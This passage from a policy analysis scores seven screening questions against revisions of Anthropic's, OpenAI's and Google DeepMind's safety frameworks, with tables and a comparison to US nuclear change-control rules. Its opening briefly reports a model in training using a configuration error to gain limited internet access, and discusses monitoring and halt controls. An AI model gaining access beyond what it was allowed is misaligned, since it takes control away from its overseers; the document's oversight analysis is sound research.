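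That rule had already failed once. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post. The summary also reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

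If OpenAI had made these changes by editing the Preparedness Framework, they would mostly have gone into the record of improvements. The bindingness question would have found movement in the right direction, from documentation that "should be required" to reviews that are. There are three places where the answer is "cannot tell":

- **Timing, for the monitoring rules.** The 2025 framework already required safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyberattacks. OpenAI has not said whether the July test counted as such use, so outsiders cannot know whether it had broken its own rule.
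- **Authority and bindingness, for the stage reviews.** OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. In the framework, the group recommends the safeguards for a release. The new phrase might make its advice optional, or it might extend its work to earlier stages where it had no fixed role.
- **Authority, for the Preparedness team.** Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained. The Next Web treated the break-up as a fact the next day. The company's legal framework, two months older, still gives its Head of Preparedness the right to propose changes.

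The screening questions apply to framework revisions, so they would not have been asked about OpenAI's blog posts. This matters less while the posts add protections than it will if OpenAI withdraws those protections. OpenAI can stop monitoring models at Sol's level without revising any framework, and it does not have to announce that it has stopped.

OpenAI has promised to bring the new practices into the rewritten Preparedness Framework and intends to involve outside organisations. No new edition appears to have been published by early December, so there is nothing to score. On 29 October OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a separate document that describes how it wants its models to behave (CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

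When the new framework appears, its score will depend on which earlier text scorers compare it with. If it requires token-by-token monitoring only for models at Critical, that is a new safeguard compared with the 2025 text, and the revision gets seven "no" answers. Compared with the August post, the same rule removes a safeguard for models at Sol's level, so the safeguard question gets a "yes". The August post is the fairer comparison because OpenAI says it follows that rule, but scorers can only use it if somebody has kept a dated copy of each post.

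Outsiders have gained some access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work with OpenAI's internal models, training data and monitoring systems. The evaluators get information but no power to decide, so the answer to the authority question is "no", as it was for the Trust's briefings at Anthropic. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Whatever laws the suit relies on, SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow the framework it wrote for regulators, which does not include the August monitoring rules.

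### Answers the questions would have given

| Change | "Yes" | "Cannot tell" | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a framework for regulators | | | Separate document |
| Anthropic adds a framework for regulators | | | Separate document |
| Anthropic postpones the extreme-security prototype | Timing | | Roadmap |
| Anthropic's 90 days for the Constitution start at deployment | | Timing | Roadmap |
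| Anthropic retires its goal on the Constitution | Detection, timing | | Roadmap |
| OpenAI requires monitoring in training | | Timing | Blog post |
| OpenAI adds reviews that the Safety Advisory Group "may" see | | Authority, bindingness | Blog post |
| OpenAI reportedly disbands its Preparedness team | | Authority | Press report, disputed |

None of these changes belongs to the twelve revisions, so they stay out of the totals.

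## What each question caught, missed and flagged wrongly

The seven questions flagged 82 of the 89 changes scored across the twelve revisions, including all 28 weakenings in the reference list. Analysts judged nine of the other flagged changes neutral or better, and nobody published a verdict on the remaining 45.

Each cell in the table gives the weakenings caught, the false alarms and the unjudged flags, in that order. An empty cell means the question flagged nothing in that revision.

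| Revision | Safeguard | Threshold | Detection | Coverage | Authority | Bindingness | Timing | Changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 3/0/0 | 3/1/1 | 2/0/1 | 1/0/1 | 1/0/2 | 4/0/1 | 4/0/0 | 8/1/4 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | | | 1/0/0 | | | | | 1/0/0 |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 1/0/0 | | | | | 1/0/0 | | 1/0/0 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 1/0/3 | 2/0/3 | 0/0/3 | 0/0/3 | 0/1/2 | 4/1/0 | 3/0/1 | 4/2/11 |
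| Anthropic 3.1 | | 0/0/1 | | | | | 0/0/1 | 0/0/1 |
| Anthropic 3.2 | | | | | 0/1/1 | | | 0/1/1 |
| Anthropic 3.3 | | 0/0/1 | 0/0/2 | | | | 0/0/1 | 0/0/3 |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 0/0/1 | 0/0/1 | 1/0/0 | | 1/0/0 | | 2/0/1 | 2/0/2 |
| OpenAI 2 | 2/1/0 | 3/3/0 | 2/1/1 | 3/1/0 | 1/0/2 | 3/0/0 | 3/2/0 | 11/5/3 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | | 1/0/1 | 0/0/1 | 1/0/0 | | 0/0/3 | 1/0/6 | 1/0/7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 0/0/1 | 0/0/4 | | | 0/0/1 | 0/0/2 | | 0/0/7 |
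| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 0/0/1 | 0/0/1 | 0/0/3 | | | 0/0/2 | 0/0/1 | 0/0/6 |
| **Total** | 7/1/6 | 9/4/13 | 6/1/11 | 5/1/4 | 3/2/8 | 12/1/8 | 13/2/11 | 28/9/45 |

The question columns count a change once for each "yes" it received, so they add up to 128 flags. The last column counts each change only once.

### The two ratios

The first ratio is the share of the 28 listed weakenings that a question flagged. The second is the share of a question's flags that matched listed weakenings. The bindingness question, for example, caught 12 weakenings, so its first ratio is 12/28, or 43%. It also raised one false alarm and eight unjudged flags, for a total of 21 flags, so its second ratio is 12/21, or 57%.

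| Question | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Listed weakenings flagged | Flags that were weakenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 7 | 21 | 1 | 7/28 = 25% | 7/14 = 50% |
| Threshold | 9 | 19 | 4 | 9/28 = 32% | 9/26 = 35% |
| Detection | 6 | 22 | 1 | 6/28 = 21% | 6/18 = 33% |
| Coverage | 5 | 23 | 1 | 5/28 = 18% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Authority | 3 | 25 | 2 | 3/28 = 11% | 3/13 = 23% |
| Bindingness | 12 | 16 | 1 | 12/28 = 43% | 12/21 = 57% |
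| Timing | 13 | 15 | 2 | 13/28 = 46% | 13/26 = 50% |
| All seven together | 28 | 0 | 9 | 28/28 = 100% | 28/82 = 34% |

The 34% in the last row is a minimum because it assumes that all 45 unjudged flagged changes were harmless. If all 45 were weakenings, the figure would be 73/82, or 89%. Leaving them out gives 28/37, or 76%, but that figure depends on which changes critics chose to write about. Narrowing the range requires reading and judging the 45 changes.

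The number of cases is small, so one weakening moves the first ratio by almost four percentage points. The authority question has only five judged flags. Nineteen of the 28 weakenings come from two revisions, Anthropic's 2.0 and OpenAI's 2, and a handful of critics supplied most of the verdicts on them. Even if the 28 were independent, a set of questions that caught only 90% of weakenings on average would catch all 28 about one time in 19.

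### The questions in turn

The safeguard question's best catch was the footnote that excluded insiders with access from Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. The standard kept its name and main text, so the question caught this only because it includes the word "narrow". The question's worst miss was the change to Anthropic's promise to pause, because a pause is a response to inadequate protections and not itself a protection. Its one false alarm was over a sentence on evidence of alignment that OpenAI deleted and replaced with a much better section. Improvements are recorded separately, so the question could not take the replacement into account.

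The threshold question caused four of the nine false alarms. Three concerned reworded definitions of dangerous ability in weapons or cyberattacks. Some imaginable model would pass the old test and fail the new one, which is enough for a "yes" even when a critic thought the new definitions were about as strong overall. The question was most useful on OpenAI's Critical level for AI research, which no other question flagged. It missed OpenAI's release rule because it covers only capability thresholds, and the old limit of Medium applied to the risk remaining after safeguards.

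Only the detection question caught that Anthropic had dropped its promise to prepare the next safety level's tests in advance, because the phrase "a smaller margin before a threshold" covers lost preparation time as well as a lost numerical buffer. It missed Anthropic's new elicitation standard, which might demand more or less effort than the old one. It wrongly flagged OpenAI's decision to stop rerunning its tests on protected models, because the word "rarer" applies to any drop in testing, whether or not the tests measured anything.

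The coverage question raised ten flags, seven of them on changes that the threshold question also flagged. The only change it caught that no other question did was OpenAI's removal of "unknown unknowns", a category without a threshold of its own. It missed the removal of Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold because Anthropic still tracked AI research at a higher level, so the harm was still covered. Its one false alarm was OpenAI's move of nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list. The critic who accepted that move was comparing the size of the dangers, which the question does not cover.

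The authority question raised two false alarms, both about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gaining power, because its phrase "move to someone else" covers transfers in either direction. Its best catch was the end of monthly risk reports to OpenAI's board, which it would have missed without the words "be informed". It missed the change that made OpenAI's outside audits discretionary, because the old text let an internal group set the audit schedule and a scorer could not tell whether any power had moved.

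The bindingness question's best catch is Anthropic's promise to pause. The question also has the highest second ratio, perhaps because critics and scorers can easily see a change from "will" to "should". It is weak where a duty stays compulsory but becomes harder to check. For example, when Anthropic replaced set tasks and pass marks with a written Capability Report, staff still had to make a case, so the requirement had not become a goal or a recommendation. The false alarm was the promise on ASL-3 safeguards, where Anthropic now "expects" to succeed.

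The timing question caught the most, including the three-month testing interval that Anthropic had overrun by three days. It was the only question to flag OpenAI's new release rule. It wrongly flagged OpenAI's reworded High levels for weapons and cyberattacks, because any edit to a rule that is about to apply gets a "yes", whether the edit tightens or loosens it.

The timing question's worst miss was the insider footnote, because outsiders did not know at the time that Anthropic was about to need the standard. The answer was "cannot tell" for 43 of the 89 changes, including 12 of the 15 weakenings it missed. A developer's own staff could answer most of these unanswered cases, so the timing question would probably improve more than the other six if companies applied the questions themselves before publishing.

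### Whether fewer questions would do

One way to test a question is to remove it and count how many more weakenings go unflagged. Removing the safeguard question leaves three more unflagged. Removing any one of the threshold, detection, coverage, bindingness or timing questions leaves one more, and removing the authority question makes no difference to the count.

Dropping the authority question would cut the flagged changes from 82 to 73 and the false alarms from nine to seven, and raise the second ratio from 34% to 38%. The question adds nothing on the reference list, but that list is a poor test of it because it was made from published criticism, and critics wrote little about who receives which document. Seven of the nine flags that would disappear have no published verdict. They include the end of the Trust's quarterly report and of Anthropic's duty to tell the US government when a model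 needs more than basic safeguards.

Just three questions, on safeguards, thresholds and timing, together catch 24 of the 28 weakenings (86%), with 54 flags and five false alarms. Their second ratio is 24/54, or 44%. The four weakenings they miss concern the tests prepared in advance, the "unknown unknowns", OpenAI's monthly reports and its outside audits. Someone with only an hour could reasonably start with these three questions.

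The 86% is optimistic, however, because these three questions were chosen as the best of the 35 possible sets of three on the same 28 weakenings used to score them. Another set might do better on the next revision. This set also depends on the timing question, which outsiders often cannot answer. The other six questions together catch 27 of the 28.

### One flag for the whole revision

A simpler rule would require a developer to justify a whole revision whenever any question gets a "yes". That rule flags all twelve revisions. Seven of them contain a listed weakening, so its flags are right 58% of the time, the same as picking revisions at random.

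The rule therefore doesn't distinguish weakening from tightening. It flags Anthropic's version 3.2, whose three main changes gave the Trust more power or information, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which an outside reviewer called a meaningful improvement.

Setting a minimum number of flagged changes does not fix the rule. Anthropic's 2.2 has one flagged change, and critics regarded it as a serious retreat. Google's 3.1 has six and no listed weakening. A minimum of eight would pick out four revisions, all with listed weakenings, but would miss Anthropic's 2.1, 2.2 and 3.4. Including 2.1 and 2.2 would require a minimum of one, which would flag every revision.

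Flagging single changes avoids this problem. For version 2.2, a reader goes straight to the footnote, and for version 3.2, Anthropic has to explain only two transfers of power. But this approach requires more justifications: 42 from Anthropic, 21 from Google DeepMind and 19 from OpenAI over 21 months. That is about four a month in total, and many would need only a sentence.

The screening burden is light by nuclear standards. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), an American reactor's operator carries out about 475 screenings and five full evaluations a year under the nuclear rule. About one change in 95 therefore reaches full evaluation, against 82 of the 89 changes scored here. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the AI count leaves out most improvements and typing corrections. Even so, the contrast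 points to a limit of the seven questions, which are fairly good at telling losses from gains but do little to separate serious losses from slight ones.

### Three disputed changes, scored the other way

Some of the answers could reasonably have gone the other way. Three of the most disputed are worth scoring again.

Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and GovAI records a continuing debate over how strong Anthropic's promise to pause ever was. If the promise was never firm, the revision loosened no binding commitment, and Anthropic was not about to have to meet one. The answers to the bindingness and timing questions would then both be "no", and the questions would miss the most criticised change in any of the twelve revisions.

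The same reading could apply to every higher-level commitment that Anthropic turned into advice in version 3.0. The bindingness question would then catch 8 of 28 weakenings (29%) instead of 12, and its second ratio would be 8/17 (47%). Other questions would still flag the rest.

**OpenAI's release rule.** The original answers matched the new High level with the old High level before safeguards, so only the timing question flagged the change. A scorer who refused to count OpenAI's forecast about its models would answer "cannot tell" on timing, and no question would flag it. If the new level instead matches the old one after safeguards, the threshold question also gets a "yes", and its ratios rise slightly, to 10/28 (36%) and 10/27 (37%). Detecting the change would then no longer depend on the timing question alone.

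Analysts disagreed over whether OpenAI weakened its framework by removing persuasion from its tracked categories. If the removal did not weaken the framework, it is a false alarm, and the list of weakenings shrinks to 27.

| Reading | Listed weakenings flagged | Flags that were weakenings |
|---|---|---|
| As first scored | 28/28 = 100% | 28/82 = 34% |
| The pause was never a firm promise | 27/28 = 96% | 27/81 = 33% |
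| OpenAI's forecast does not count | 27/28 = 96% | 27/81 = 33% |
| Removing persuasion was not a weakening | 27/27 = 100% | 27/82 = 33% |
| All three together | 25/27 = 93% | 25/80 = 31% |

The ratios barely change, but they weight every weakening equally. A set of questions that scored 96% but missed the dropped pause commitment would be hard to recommend.

### San Onofre

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, has also been tested in retrospect. In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison installed new steam generators in the two working reactors at its San Onofre plant. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. Edison evaluated the replacement under the rule and concluded that it did not need a licence amendment, except for a few related matters such as the rules for inspecting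 tubes. Since 1989, 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under the same rule, and six had done so after an amendment.

In January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. The dose to the public was a tiny fraction of the legal limit, but inspectors found that more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other. Edison never restarted either reactor and closed the plant in June 2013.

NRC officials then spent years examining whether the screening had failed. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, concluded that the screening had no bearing on the leak. The designers had made an error in modelling the flow of water and steam, and nobody recognised it, so the evaluation never considered it. The reviewers judged the rule still adequate, even for large and complex replacements, because checking a design is a separate,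 earlier step.

The agency's inspector general was less satisfied. In 2009, an NRC team had examined Edison's paperwork as one of 35 items in a routine sample and found nothing wrong. Specialists who read the same package after the shutdown found weak support for some conclusions, and changes that Edison should have considered for screening but had not listed. The NRC later told operators that Edison had failed to identify at least 14 changed methods of analysis that needed evaluation (NRC, 2016).

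Officials with full access to the files disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The leader of the NRC's inspection team thought it had not. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell. A former deputy regional administrator said that, in hindsight, Edison should have asked for one and that the NRC would not have approved the design. In its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (October 2015), the NRC sided with Edison, apart from one minor violation.

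That violation concerned a new computer program for calculating stresses. The rule allows a switch to another method if the NRC has approved that method "for the intended application". Inspectors accepted the switch because the NRC had approved the program for similar uses at other plants. The inspector general objected that approval for similar uses is not approval for the intended one. The director accepted that Edison had shown approval for the intended use. Six months later, the NRC told operators that some of the examples Edison had cited were research reports, which do not count as approval.

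Two of these problems apply to AI frameworks. A screening covers only changes somebody has identified, and six of the eleven listed weakenings in OpenAI's second framework appear in neither of the company's summaries. A scorer who worked from the summaries would have made Edison's mistake. A change can also get seven "no" answers and leave a bad rule in place. Google's threshold for deceptive models was as vague after version 3.1 as before it, so the questions had nothing to flag.

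The comparison is limited because the nuclear rule was backed by a regulator and the dispute was over one project with thousands of pages of engineering records. But trained inspectors could not settle on an answer even with those records, so one reader's judgment about the word "narrow" in a public policy document deserves less confidence than a percentage suggests.

### Hindsight

An inspector who reviewed Southern California Edison's package in 2009 said he might have probed further with the experience he had gained since. Edison's *Root Cause Evaluation* (2012) includes a general warning that its conclusions draw on results learned after the fact and are not a judgement on whether decisions were reasonable at the time.

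The same warning applies to the seven questions, which are newer than all twelve revisions. "Gain an exception" fits the clauses on careless rivals that Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted, and "already broken the requirement" fits Anthropic's admissions of October 2024. This fit partly explains the perfect first ratio. Scorers may use only facts public on the day, which keeps later events out of their answers but not out of the wording of the questions.

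Comparing the texts line by line turned up three losses that no analyst had listed and no question flagged. Anthropic's 2.1 dropped both a forecast of stronger security for automated research and a promise to update its list of thresholds, and Google's 3.0 deleted its last mention of a pause. Adding these three to the list gives a rough correction of the first ratio, to 28/31, or 90%. That may be too low, because it counts the unlisted losses that the questions missed but not the ones they flagged. If all 45 unjudged flags also count as weakenings, the ratio is 73/76, or 96%. Both figures come from texts that the questions had already been fitted to.

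### What a fair test would need

The next opportunity is probably OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework. For a useful test, somebody would have to publish dated questions and scoring rules before the text appears, then leave them unchanged even if they proved awkward. Nuclear experience suggests they will. Dapas and colleagues found a potentially misleading sentence in the nuclear industry's guidance on changed methods of analysis more than fourteen years after the NRC endorsed the guidance, and only because Edison's evaluation had quoted the sentence.

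At least three people should score the revision separately, from the full old and new texts, before they read any commentary. The percentage of changes they agree on can be misleading, because the questions produce so many flags that scorers will often agree by chance. Suppose two scorers each flag 80 of 100 changes. If they flagged at random, they would still agree on about 68 (64 shared flags and 4 shared passes). If they actually agree on 84, they are only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is a Cohen's kappa of (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5.

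A different group should compile the reference list without seeing the questions or the answers, and should judge every change in the revision, including minor ones. That would eliminate unjudged flags, which add more uncertainty to the second ratio than all the disputed readings combined.

Scorers could also receive some pairs of texts in reverse order, with company names removed, so that a tightening reads as a loosening. The authority question should flag transfers of power in both directions, but answers to the other six should change when the order is reversed. If they often stay the same, the scorers are reacting to any change, whatever its direction.

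The small number of cases will remain a problem. A test would need about 59 listed weakenings, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the questions catch at least 95% of weakenings. The three companies produced 28 in 21 months, so collecting 59 at that pace would take nearly four years. Including revisions by the other nine companies with published frameworks could speed this up, as long as whoever settles the wording of the questions has not read those revisions first.
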